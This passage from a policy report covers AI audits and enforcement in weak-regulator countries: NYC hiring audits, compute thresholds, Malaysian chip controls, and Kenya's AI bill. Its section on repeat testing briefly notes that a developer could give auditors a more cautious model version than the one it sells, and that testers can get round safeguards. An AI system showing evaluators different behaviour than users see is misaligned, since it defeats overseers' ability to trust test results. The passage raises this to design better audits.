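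New York employers also have a reason not to publish unfavourable audits, which could help rejected applicants sue for discrimination. That may be why the published results look so good. An American rule of thumb treats hiring as suspect if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the rate for the group selected most often. In the first 13 distinct reports that researchers found, 96% of the ratios were above that threshold.

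Gerchick and colleagues show that missing data could hide many worse results. Suppose software selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.9. If the software also rejected 40 women who did not state their sex, the true ratio would be 0.64. The law requires an audit but sets no minimum ratio, so the employer could still use the software.

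The city's enforcement was also weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes how the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reviewed the law's first two years. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the state auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department.

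A shortage of expertise explains only part of this. Staff could have consulted the city's technology office about possible violations but didn't, and they didn't use their own enforcement workbook. New York is a rich city with a large government, so an audit law can fail in rich places too. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including asking some employers to demonstrate their software. The department has since gained money, staff and a more aggressive commissioner, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), but it is too early to know whether enforcement of the hiring law will improve.

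### Who audits AI in poorer countries

Few organisations audit AI in the countries where regulators are weakest. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) report that fewer than twenty external audits and assessments were published in ten years on AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. They found no full audit in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. Latin American governments alone have at least 234 known algorithms. The United Kingdom, by contrast, had 524 firms selling AI assurance in 2024, 84 of them specialists.

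Galdon Clavell and Magaard's own organisation, Eticas, did much of the work they count. It audited Robot Laura, a system that predicts which patients in Brazilian hospitals will deteriorate. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned that audit and published it with Eticas. Eticas also audited a Latin American government's system for scoring 3.9 million children by their risk of needing protection, and found that in practice the system detected poverty. The report, delivered in March 2020, was never published, so other governments could not learn from it and it could not help the children being scored.

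Auditors often cannot get access to the systems either. Amnesty International tried to audit software that the Indian state of Telangana uses to match people's records, but it could not examine the system, so it published its method instead. In Buenos Aires, a court ordered technical experts to examine the city's facial recognition system. They found that officials had used it to search for more than 15,000 people who were not on the list of fugitives, although the law allowed searches only for people on that list. If a country with a weak regulator requires audits, auditors therefore need a legal right of access and a court willing to enforce it.

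Galdon Clavell and Magaard blame the shortage of audits on a lack of funding and argue that auditors will appear once somebody has to pay for audits. They want development banks and foundations to require independent audits of the AI systems they finance. Eticas would probably gain business from such a rule, but the Gujarat experiment offers some support for the argument, because more auditors volunteered than it needed when the fee rose to cover the work. However, Gujarat already had certified firms and engineering colleges, and many countries have no equivalent for AI. They might have to hire foreign firms at first, and some of those firms would also hope for work from the developers they were auditing.

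A development bank could choose and pay the auditor, as Gujarat's central fund did. The bank has leverage over a ministry that wants its money, but much less over a company whose chatbot people use without any public funding.

### Repeating a test of a model

Gujarat's reform depended on cheap repeat measurements. An engineer could measure the same chimney a few days later with the same standard method and compare the result with the auditor's. The travel, sampling and laboratory work for an audit cost about 26,000 rupees, or $520. Pollution varies from day to day, so one mismatch proved little, but an auditor whose readings were always lower than the engineers' was almost certainly cheating.

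Some claims about AI are nearly as easy to check. A second auditor with the same records can recalculate the selection rates that New York requires. Getting those records can be difficult, because the software's vendor often holds them, while the law places its duties on the employer.

A claim that a model is safe is much harder to check, because it is usually a claim that something will almost never happen. Suppose a developer says its model gives dangerous help in fewer than one in 10,000 attempts. To be 95% confident that this is true, a tester would need about 30,000 attempts without a failure. The computing might be cheap, but if an expert spent five minutes judging each answer, the work would take 2,500 hours. Software could do most of the judging, but someone would then have to check the software.

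A perfect test result would apply only to the kinds of request the tester tried. A more skilful tester might quickly find a way round the model's safeguards. If two auditors disagree, the regulator cannot assume that one was dishonest, as it could if they had measured the same chimney's emissions, because one may have been better at the job. Paying auditors for accuracy, as Gujarat did, requires a true value to compare their reports with, and nobody has one for many safety claims.

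The audited company can also prepare for the audit. Plants in Gujarat knew the dates of their audits and could run their filters harder on the day, which is one reason the repeat visits were unannounced. An AI developer could likewise give the auditor a more cautious version of its model than the one it sells. A regulator could send the auditor's questions to the public version and compare the answers, but if they differed, it would have trouble telling deception from an ordinary update.

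A weak regulator could still catch the simplest kind of fraud, in which the auditor never runs the tests. It could require auditors to keep every question and answer, and developers to keep the version the auditors tested. An outside engineer could then rerun a random sample of the questions on that version. The answers would vary somewhat, but invented results would probably stand out. Rerunning the questions would not show whether the auditor had chosen good tests.

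## Compute thresholds in countries with few AI chips

The amount of computation used to train a model is a single number, unlike the model's safety, and a regulator can estimate it without testing the model. But the evidence is hard to get, because most countries have few of the chips that developers train on, and foreign companies own most of the rest.

### Estimating training computation

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and software adjusts its parameters (another name for its weights) to improve the predictions. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations to make the prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out the adjustment. This gives a rule of thumb:

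training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would take about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, just under the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. Meta disclosed both numbers for its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024 (405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens), so anyone could work out that training took about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

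Many developers publish neither number, so outsiders have to estimate them. Schwab and colleagues used published estimates to decide which jurisdictions had a frontier developer, and placed France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere below 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Such estimates are good enough for choosing a research sample, but a company could easily dispute them in court.

The formula can also be inaccurate. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so counting all of them can overstate the computation several times. Counting only the original training text leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model tries many answers and software rewards the good ones. A regulator can check the result by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines accept either method.

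### Three laws with a threshold

| Law | Threshold | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft |
| California SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Publish a transparency report before release and report critical safety incidents. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their risk assessments |
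| South Korea's AI Framework Act and 2026 decree | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry |

Llama 3.1 is over the European threshold but under the other two. Exceeding the European threshold only creates a presumption that a model poses a systemic risk. A provider can argue that its model lacks the capabilities to pose one, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. South Korea combines its threshold with a power to designate models and a test of how people use them.

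Seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied define general-purpose AI or a type of it, but only the EU and South Korea use a threshold or designation to decide which models a rule covers. The other fifteen rely on a written description, the kind of content a model produces, or both. A weak regulator would probably do better with a numerical threshold, because a company can more easily dispute whether its model is "advanced" or "widely used" than whether it exceeds a set number.

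The EU's compute threshold applies to any provider that offers its model in the EU, wherever it trained the model, and foreign providers must appoint a representative there. A country with no AI chips could therefore copy the rule, but it would still need a way to find out how much compute the provider used for training, and enough leverage to make the provider comply.

### Chips, power and what officials can see

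An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. If it achieves 40% of that in practice, it performs about 3.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations in 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. The chip draws about 700 watts, or roughly 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the rest of the server, the network and the cooling.

| | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|
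| Chips needed for 90 days | 3,200 | 32,000 |
| Servers, at eight chips each | 400 | 4,000 |
| Electrical power | 4.5 megawatts | 45 megawatts |
| Electricity over 90 days | 9.7 gigawatt-hours | 97 gigawatt-hours |

The larger run would be hard to hide from a government that looked for it. A site that draws 45 megawatts needs a substation and a contract with the power company, which knows about the project long before any servers arrive. The builder needs permits for the cooling plant and backup generators, and the importer has to declare 4,000 servers to customs. A small regulator could collect this information from other public bodies without employing any AI specialists.

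A run at the European threshold would be much harder to notice, since an existing data centre could supply the 4.5 megawatts it needs. A developer could also use fewer chips for longer, reaching 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP with a thousand chips in about 290 days. With chips two and a half times as fast, the 90-day run would need about 1,300.

None of these records shows what the chips computed. The same servers can train one large model, train ten small ones or answer users' questions. Power use is a weak clue to which of these they are doing. Demand from users tends to fall at night, while a training run continues, but a data centre with customers in several time zones might show no dip either. A developer can also split a run between sites in different countries, so that no single regulator sees all of it.

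The data centre's billing records would help more. Even at full speed, a chip of this kind needs about 2.8 million hours to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A customer that rented fewer chip-hours than that cannot have crossed the European threshold at that site, though it may have done some of the training elsewhere. An accountant could check this, but the regulator would need a legal right to see the records, and a reseller's name on them might hide the real user.

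### Who hosts AI computing, and who owns it

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) separates three things that governments tend to confuse: how much AI computing a country has on its territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of those that supply the chips. It examines the "cloud regions" (clusters of large data centres that rent out computing) run by nine American, Chinese and European providers.

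ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of the 225 cloud regions identified had AI chips. These were in 33 countries, only 24 of which had chips suited to training. Of the 132 regions, the United States had 26, China 22 and the EU 27. Brazil was the only country in South America with any, and South Africa the only one in Africa.

Ownership of the regions is more concentrated than their location. American companies ran 87 of them, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. Since only 26 regions were in the United States, American companies must have run at least 61 abroad. Nvidia, an American company, supplied most of the chips in these regions.

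The census's nine providers account for over 70% of spending on public cloud services, according to the OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, but it leaves out smaller local providers and the private data centres that some developers use. It also counts a region with a few hundred chips the same as one with a hundred thousand, so it is better evidence of which countries have some AI computing than of how much they have.

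*Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes an earlier census that divided the world into a "Compute North" that can develop AI, a "Compute South" that can mainly run it, and a "Compute Desert" that can do neither. Enforcement depends more on whether a country has the developer, the data centre or only the users.

When a developer's team trains models in a country, officials there can question the engineers and demand the training records, and the company has staff and assets within their reach. Few governments are in this position, because nearly all frontier developers are in the United States and China. Having suitable chips in the country is not enough, because a developer on another continent can rent them.

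In countries that host data centres for foreign companies, the government controls land, building permits and grid connections, so it has leverage over the data centre's operator. It has much less over a developer that rents the chips remotely. It could require the operator to report large customers, but a strict host may lose investment to a less strict neighbour. South Africa shows that a country can host AI chips without any rules for the models. It withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026, and Schwab and colleagues found no provisions there aimed at general-purpose AI.

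Most countries only use AI models. They have no power contracts or customs records to check, so enforcing a compute threshold in their law depends on what the developer or another government discloses. Their leverage is control over access to their customers, as it was for Nigeria against Meta.

### Malaysia's chip rules

Malaysia shows that a country can miss much of what happens in its fast-growing data centre industry. Approved investment in data centres rose from RM1.25 billion in 2021 to RM95.8 billion (about $23 billion) in the first half of 2026, or 44% of all approved investment, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). The industry has about 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, and people in it estimate that half serves the Chinese market. A training run at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would use about 3% of the total capacity, so it would not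 stand out in national electricity figures.

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China and has pressed Malaysia to stop companies from sending them on there. On 14 July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, announced that anyone exporting advanced US-made AI chips, or moving them through the country, would need a permit. MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) based this requirement on an existing law, the Strategic Trade Act 2010, and described it as a way to close a gap while the ministry considered adding the chips to its list of controlled goods. A year later, Malaysia's notification to the World Trade Organization still classed them as "unlisted" goods (WTO, 2026).

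The announcement went further than the law behind it. The relevant section of the Act requires 30 days' notice only from someone who knows or has reason to suspect that the goods will be used for a restricted activity, which the Act defines in terms of weapons of mass destruction. *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), by the law firm Rahmat Lim, concludes that, read plainly, the section requires no notice from an exporter who has no such suspicion, though the ministry might insist on it anyway. On that reading, officials would have to prove what an exporter knew or had reason to suspect, which is much harder than counting chips.

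The maximum fine for a company is RM20 million, nearly $5 million. That is the price of about 160 chips if each sells for $30,000, so the fine alone might not deter a large shipment. Individuals also risk up to ten years in prison, which is probably the stronger deterrent.

The permit rule also covers only chips that leave the country. Teoh reports that Malaysia requires no licence to import chips and does not make data centres disclose who uses them. Nvidia, the American supplier, does require its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers, and it limits Chinese business to 49% of their services.

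This became a problem in November 2026, when allegations that chips had been diverted to China drew attention to a cloud company with a Malaysian subsidiary. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, first said that the subsidiary was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence or formal foreign request. On 12 November he added that he could not see what law would apply if the subsidiary had bought the chips for its own data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

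Within a week, Malaysia was investigating the subsidiary. The minister said the country had still received no evidence of illegal re-exports (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026), so the change was probably due more to American pressure than to new facts. The parent company denies wrongdoing. The ministry also began working with the customs service on a wider review of chip shipments under Malaysian law (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026).

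Malaysia then ordered the operators of its 117 approved data centre projects not to do business with seven companies that Washington had blacklisted. On 1 December the minister told parliament he had asked the United States for a list of importers, because "we don't even know who are importing these chips", as The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports. Nobody seems to have reported a prosecution under the 2025 permit rule by early December. The clearest enforcement so far is the order to the data centres, which applied an American blacklist.

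Malaysia could track AI chips without more engineers. Customs officers could count servers if importers had to declare the chips inside, and the law could require data centres to name their customers. Malaysia had the leverage to demand both because data centre operators needed its land and electricity, but it also wanted their investment. The government is now considering a law to monitor data centres. It expects applicants for new sites to disclose the operator, the location and the number of AI chips.

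Malaysia does not have a compute threshold, but those disclosures could also support one. A site with 3,000 H100-class chips could not reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a year even at full speed, so a regulator using that threshold could usually leave such sites alone and concentrate on the largest ones.

### Dependence on American export policy

Malaysia's permits depend partly on decisions in Washington. *MITI Directive on Export, Transshipment and Transit of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Chips* requires applications to include a re-export licence from the chip's country of origin. The supply of new chips also depends partly on American policy, which has been unstable. In January 2025 the US government issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. In May it said it would not enforce the system, and in November 2026 it formally withdrew most of it and introduced new controls.

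The new rule took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the user has an American parent company, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Before the rule appeared, bankers told Teoh that about half the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled while lenders waited to see what the US government would do.

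A second part of the rule applies worldwide. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau wants to stop companies from renting chips remotely to get round the limits on chip sales (BIS, 2026).

The American threshold for "a large amount" measures installed hardware, not completed training. It is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 10<sup>15</sup> 16-bit operations a second scores 16,000, so 750 such chips reach the limit. They would need more than a year to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The rule also adds together data centres that work as a single unit, which makes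 it harder to stay under the limit by splitting the chips between sites.

A host country could borrow this approach for a safety rule, because its inspectors can count the chips in a building but not the operations used to train a model. However, a chip limit also covers data centres that only answer users' questions, so it works best as a trigger for disclosing customers, not for the full set of safety duties.

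The United States can enforce its rule because it can withhold chips that data centres need. The News International reports that Malaysia also has RM233 billion of semiconductor trade with the United States to protect. But Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, has refused conditions that would bar Chinese companies from investing. A country that depends on both the United States and China may enforce what the United States insists on and little more. The US rule is meant to limit China's access to computing rather than to make AI models safe for Malaysians.

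### How quickly thresholds go out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. If it halved every eight months, a developer could match a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP model with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP after about 27 months. The new model would be as capable as one covered by the rules in California and South Korea, but its training computation would be far below their thresholds.

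Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between computation and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for a fixed threshold to work. Developers can train a small model on a large model's answers, which transfers some of the large model's ability with a fraction of the computation. They can also let a model compute for longer when it answers a question, which improves the answer without adding to the computation used in training. Spending on training has also grown, so a fixed threshold covers more models each year, including some that are no longer among the most capable.

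*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends thresholds but accepts that computation is a crude measure of risk and would use it only as a first filter. A developer can calculate the computation before training begins, and outsiders can check it more easily than most alternatives. Regulators would then evaluate the models above the threshold to decide what precautions each needs. This answers much of the objection that thresholds catch harmless large models. It does less about dangerous small models, unless the regulator can also designate models below the threshold, as the EU and South Korea allow.

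Governments can also change the threshold. The European Commission can change the EU's without a new act of parliament, and South Korea set its threshold in a decree, which is easier to amend than a statute. California's technology department has to recommend updates every year, but they take effect only if the legislature passes them.

Both remedies need experts who know what current models can do, and weak regulators have few of them. A weak regulator could instead tie its rule to a list that a better-equipped regulator maintains, such as the list of models with systemic risk that the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to publish. Ghana could require every provider with a model on that list and customers in Ghana to name a local representative and send Ghana the incident reports it sends to the Commission. Smaller medicines regulators take a similar approach, called reliance,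 when they adopt a foreign regulator's decision. Ghana would not have to update the list itself, but the list could miss a model that its developer never offered in Europe.

Thresholds on training compute would not cover harmful systems built on small models, such as software that scores borrowers or matches faces. These systems will probably account for many of the complaints regulators receive in countries that use AI but don't train it.

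## Kenya's stalled AI bill and the countries that did legislate

Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026 would have covered risky AI systems in most parts of the economy, including credit-scoring software, which training-compute thresholds miss. It would also have created a new regulator to supervise them. A Senate committee has recommended that the bill not proceed. South Korea and Vietnam brought AI laws into force in early 2026 and assigned enforcement to existing ministries.

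### What the bill would have required

The bill would have set up an Office of the Artificial Intelligence Commissioner. The commissioner could have entered premises, inspected systems and records, summoned witnesses, investigated complaints, audited AI systems and ordered companies to comply. The office would also have kept a public register of high-risk systems. A separate advisory committee would have had no enforcement powers. Oraro, a Kenyan law firm, reproduces the clauses with comments.

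The commissioner would sort AI systems into four levels of risk. The bill would ban those with "unacceptable" risk. It describes high-risk systems as those used in critical sectors, including healthcare, education, agriculture, finance, security, employment and public administration. The provider or deployer of a high-risk system would have to assess its risks and its effects on human rights before using it, keep records for five years, and be able to explain how the system reaches decisions. Providers would send the commissioner a compliance report every year.

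Companies would mostly assess themselves. The bill requires the commissioner to review assessments only for public-sector systems, and it leaves the details of audits, including any accreditation of auditors, to later regulations. It contains no compute threshold and no duty to report serious incidents.

Regulations would also have to define the risk levels. In *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a legal analysis for the University of Nairobi, Latif (2026) points out that a system that refuses mobile loans might or might not count as high-risk. Until the minister for information technology settled that, a lender could argue that the high-risk duties did not apply to it.

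Some press coverage describes a tougher bill than the one the Senate received. Ngugi (2026), in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, mentions an AI Authority and fines based on a percentage of turnover. Neither appears in the clauses that Oraro reproduces or in the Senate's summary, *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (Parliament of Kenya, 2026).

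### A fine that only small companies would notice

The most serious offences, such as using a high-risk system without assessing it, carry a fine of up to 5 million shillings (about $39,000), two years in prison, or both. Failing to disclose required information or obstructing the commissioner carries up to 1 million shillings or six months. Directors who knew of an offence and did too little to prevent it would also be guilty.

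A $39,000 fine equals about 40 minutes of revenue for a frontier developer that takes in $500 million a year, the level at which California's strictest duties begin. Meta earns that much from advertising in less than eight seconds. For a hypothetical Nairobi start-up with annual revenue of 20 million shillings, the fine equals three months' revenue.

Small companies face lower fines under Kenya's data protection law than under the AI bill, because the law caps their fines at 1% of turnover. The start-up could be fined at most 200,000 shillings under that law, but up to 5 million under the bill. A large company could be fined up to 5 million under either. The threat of prison is also uneven, because the police can arrest a founder in Nairobi much more easily than a director in California.

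Oraro considers the penalties proportionate and sufficient to deter. That seems right for a mid-sized Kenyan company, but the penalties seem too small to deter a frontier developer and might put a start-up out of business.

These penalties also require a criminal conviction, so a prosecutor would have to prove each offence in court. The commissioner could impose administrative fines without a conviction, but the bill leaves their size to regulations, which could have set larger fines for larger companies.

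The bill also contains a drafting mistake that a defence lawyer would probably use. Clause 35 lists the offences, but its penalties are for offences under section 34, which only tells public bodies to comply with the Act. A judge might disregard such an obvious slip, though courts tend to read criminal laws strictly. The mistake would have been easy to fix before a vote.

### No budget for a large job

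The bill lets the commissioner hire deputies and other staff but doesn't say how many. The office's money would come from parliamentary allocations, grants and donations, and whatever it received in the course of its work, which could include fees. The bill doesn't set a minimum budget or impose an industry levy like the one that pays for Nigeria's telecom regulator.

Latif calls this funding "entirely inadequate" for an office that would have to assess risks across the economy, run test schemes for new products, teach the public about AI and investigate complaints. If 1,000 high-risk systems were in use and an official spent two days on each system's annual report, the reports would take 2,000 working days a year, or the work of about nine people. An office with 14 staff, the median for African data protection authorities in 2018, would have five people left for all its other duties.

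Kenya's data protection authority has been short of money, though Parliament might have funded a new AI regulator more generously. The country's AI strategy needs at least 152 billion shillings (about $1.2 billion) by 2030, according to Citizen Digital's *Senate Bill seeks establishment of AI Commissioner office with Ksh.5M fine*, so the regulator would also have had to compete for funding with the government's plans to promote AI.

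The bill's formal protections for the commissioner's independence are stronger than its provisions for funding. The Public Service Commission would shortlist candidates, and parliament would have to approve the president's choice. Latif thinks this would protect the office from political interference. However, the minister would write the regulations, submit the office's budget to parliament and recommend whether the president should dismiss the commissioner. The Public Service Commission would have to investigate first, and the bill allows dismissal only on listed grounds, but these include "incompetence". The commissioner would therefore have reason to hesitate before fining a company the government wanted to attract.

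### Why the committee rejected it

The Senate gave the bill its first reading on 2 April 2026, and its information technology committee was due to report by 2 May. News of the committee's decision came in October. Ngugi reports that the committee considered the penalties too harsh and the compliance duties too heavy for a young industry, and feared they would drive local developers out of the market. Whitehead (2026) reports in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* that the committee wants legislation to wait until Kenya has a national AI policy.

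The full Senate can still vote on the bill despite the recommendation. In August, Mzalendo's site, which tracks Kenya's parliament, listed the bill as awaiting its second reading, with no recorded vote (*The Artificial Intelligence Bill*, 2026). The Senate does not appear to have voted on it by early December.

Press reports suggest the committee rejected the bill because it expected the rules to force businesses to close, not because it doubted that Kenya could enforce them. Both problems could arise under the same law, because a weak regulator can easily enforce rules against a start-up in Nairobi that applies for a permit or wants government contracts, but may never reach the foreign company whose model the start-up uses.

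### Waiting for a policy

The burden on small developers is a good reason not to pass this version of Senator Karen Nyamu's bill. In an opinion article, *Inside Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill*, Nyongesa (2026) warns that rules designed for billion-dollar companies could also apply to a student launching a small project. The bill exempts people who use AI for personal purposes but has no exemption for small developers. A parliament could write one without waiting for a policy, or limit the heaviest duties to companies above a certain size.

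A policy could help with the choice of regulator. The government has been drafting one since November 2025, according to Citizen Digital, and EY (2026) notes that under the national strategy, regulation is expected to develop gradually as more of the economy adopts AI. Passing the bill first might have created an office that the policy then had to reorganise. But a policy carries no sanctions, and the AI bodies that Ghana, Rwanda and Indonesia promised in their policies still did not exist years later. The wait for Kenya's policy could also continue indefinitely unless parliament sets a deadline.

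Nyamu argues that existing laws have gaps because their drafters could not foresee AI, according to The Standard's *Kenya's AI Bill explained*. The lack of rules has also been challenged in court. In February 2026, iAfrica reports, the High Court issued an order on an urgent petition arguing that Kenya's lack of safeguards for high-risk AI threatened privacy and equality.

How much Kenya loses by waiting depends on what the Data Protection Act already covers. The Act lets people see, correct and erase their data, and object to its use. It also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person, and lets that person ask for a human to reconsider. A borrower whom an app rejects automatically therefore already has some protection. The Act's impact assessments also overlap with the AI bill's main duty.

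The protection is weaker if an employee approves whatever the software recommends, because the lender can argue that a person made the decision. Latif adds that the Data Protection Act requires companies to collect data for a specified purpose, whereas developers often train models on data collected for something else. The Act would be of little help where an AI system barely involves personal data, for example if a chatbot told a farmer to use ten times the safe dose of a pesticide.

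The AI bill would not have given the farmer a right to compensation either. Latif criticises it for creating duties without letting injured people sue for damages under it, which would leave enforcement to the commissioner. The farmer might still have a claim under ordinary negligence or consumer law, but would have to prove what went wrong. The committee was probably right to stop this draft, but the case for waiting is weaker in lending, where algorithms already make many decisions and regulators already supervise the companies.

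### South Korea and Vietnam

South Korea has much more money and expertise than Kenya, but it began enforcement cautiously. Its AI Framework Act came into force on 22 January 2026 under the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry said it would impose no fines for at least a year and would advise companies in the meantime.

South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, roughly half the maximum in Kenya's bill. It applies to not telling users that they are dealing with certain kinds of AI, not appointing a local representative, and disobeying an order to stop or correct a breach, all of which officials can check fairly easily. A fine that small would not deter a large developer by itself, but the orders could matter more, because companies that want to do business in South Korea have reason to stay on good terms with its government.

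Vietnam's National Assembly passed a Law on Artificial Intelligence in December 2025, and it came into force on 1 March 2026. The Ministry of Science and Technology leads enforcement. The law allows administrative penalties, criminal prosecution and compensation, but leaves the size of administrative fines to the government. Systems already in use have until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 in health, education and finance.

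| | Kenya's bill | South Korea | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Not passed | 22 January 2026 | 1 March 2026 |
| Main enforcer | New commissioner | Existing science ministry | Existing science ministry |
| Highest fine | 5 million shillings (about $39,000) on conviction; administrative fines left to regulations | 30 million won (about $20,000) | Left to the government |
| Time to adjust | None stated | No fines for at least a year | 12 or 18 months for existing systems |
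| Foreign companies | No duty to appoint a representative | Large ones must appoint a representative | Providers of high-risk systems need a local contact |

It is too early to tell whether either law changes what companies do. South Korea has suspended its fines, and most systems that were on the Vietnamese market in March 2026 do not have to comply yet. The two countries do show that a government can pass an AI law without first building a new regulator. A ministry already has staff and a budget, though it is less independent than the commissioner Kenya proposed. A science ministry may also have to promote the industry it regulates.

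Vietnam probably has more leverage over foreign providers than Kenya does. It has about 100 million people, and in 2025 its government ordered telecoms companies to block the messaging service Telegram, which makes a threat to block other services more credible. But the power to block services also lets the government silence critics, so not every country should want to copy Vietnam.

Latif finds that the largest gap in Kenya's bill also concerns foreign providers. If a Kenyan hospital used a diagnostic tool built on an American model and the tool made a mistake, Latif argues, the hospital would have duties under the bill but the model's developer would have none. The bill's text is less clear, because it defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system and puts it on the market under their own name, without saying that the provider must be in Kenya. A foreign company that sold a chatbot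 directly to Kenyans might well qualify. But the commissioner would have no local representative to send an order to, so counting the company as a provider would achieve little.

Nigeria's pending National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill would fine AI providers up to 10 million naira (about $7,000) or 2% of their annual revenue in Nigeria, according to press reports. A provider that earned $100 million there could be fined $2 million. The regulator would first have to establish how much the provider earned in Nigeria, which is difficult if customers pay a subsidiary abroad. It would then have to collect the fine, which Nigeria's competition commission has not visibly managed to do with Meta.

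### A narrower law for regulators that already exist

Kenya could instead pass a short law for organizations that deploy AI in a few sectors and leave enforcement to the regulators that license them. Lending is the obvious place to start because the Central Bank of Kenya licenses digital lenders. Latif notes that the bank's 2022 rules mention algorithmic lending but don't regulate how the algorithms reach decisions. The law could require lenders to tell applicants when software scored them, give the main reasons for a refusal, have a person review disputed decisions, and report serious failures to the central bank. An inspector could check compliance with most of these duties by applying for a loan and reading the lender's files.

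Suppose a lender makes a profit of 50 million shillings a year and saves 3 million by not reviewing disputed decisions. If the AI commissioner had a 10% chance of securing the maximum fine, the expected penalty would be 0.5 million shillings, and the lender would ignore the rule. If the central bank had the same 10% chance of suspending its licence for a year, the expected loss would be 5 million, and the lender would hire reviewers. The central bank would not need to collect a fine, and it could carry out the threat more easily than Nigeria could block WhatsApp, because borrowers can go to other lenders.

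The example depends on the central bank using its power, and the record is mixed. Digital lenders already need a licence but still attract many of the complaints to the data protection authority, so licensing alone has not made the industry behave well. Some lenders operate without a licence, and stricter rules might encourage more to do so.

Insurance would be a reasonable second sector, since the Insurance Regulatory Authority also supervises companies with local assets. Health is a harder choice because, although the potential harm is greater, Kenya's medicines regulator has not reached level 3 on WHO's scale, and a hospital cannot easily tell whether a foreign diagnostic tool is safe. A new duty in health might need to rely on approvals by a better-equipped regulator abroad.

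The AI bill allowed the commissioner to delegate powers to any regulator established by an Act of Parliament. But Latif points out that the bill had no procedure for settling disputes between the commissioner and these regulators, and no financial regulator had a seat on the advisory committee. A bank might have received conflicting orders from the commissioner and the central bank, or found that each was waiting for the other to act.

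Few sector regulators employ people who can test a model, and it would be wasteful for each to hire its own. Kenya could instead put a small team of engineers in one office for every regulator to call on, which is roughly how the economics literature recommends using scarce experts. That team would cost far less than a commissioner's office responsible for the whole economy, and it could become one later if it proved useful.

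A deployer would also have to answer for faults it did not cause. A large bank could demand test results from a foreign supplier and switch to another if the supplier refused, but a small lender might have to accept the supplier's standard terms. The law should therefore require only what a deployer can do itself, such as checking rejected loan applications for errors and keeping a person available to overrule the software.

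The narrower law would leave out many uses of AI, including hiring software, fake videos of politicians, and government systems that decide who receives benefits. It would do almost nothing about dangerous capabilities in frontier models. Kenya's bill covered more of these, but its commissioner would have had an uncertain budget and no leverage over foreign developers. In lending and probably in insurance, a short law tied to a licence would bind more companies in practice.

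## How aviation, shipping and anti-money-laundering regimes treat states that cannot enforce

Aircraft, ships and bank payments often travel from countries with weak regulators to countries with strong ones. The receiving countries cannot enforce rules inside another country, but they can refuse access to their own airports, harbours and banks. The international aviation, shipping and anti-money-laundering regimes all rely on this power, in different ways.

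### Auditing the aviation regulator

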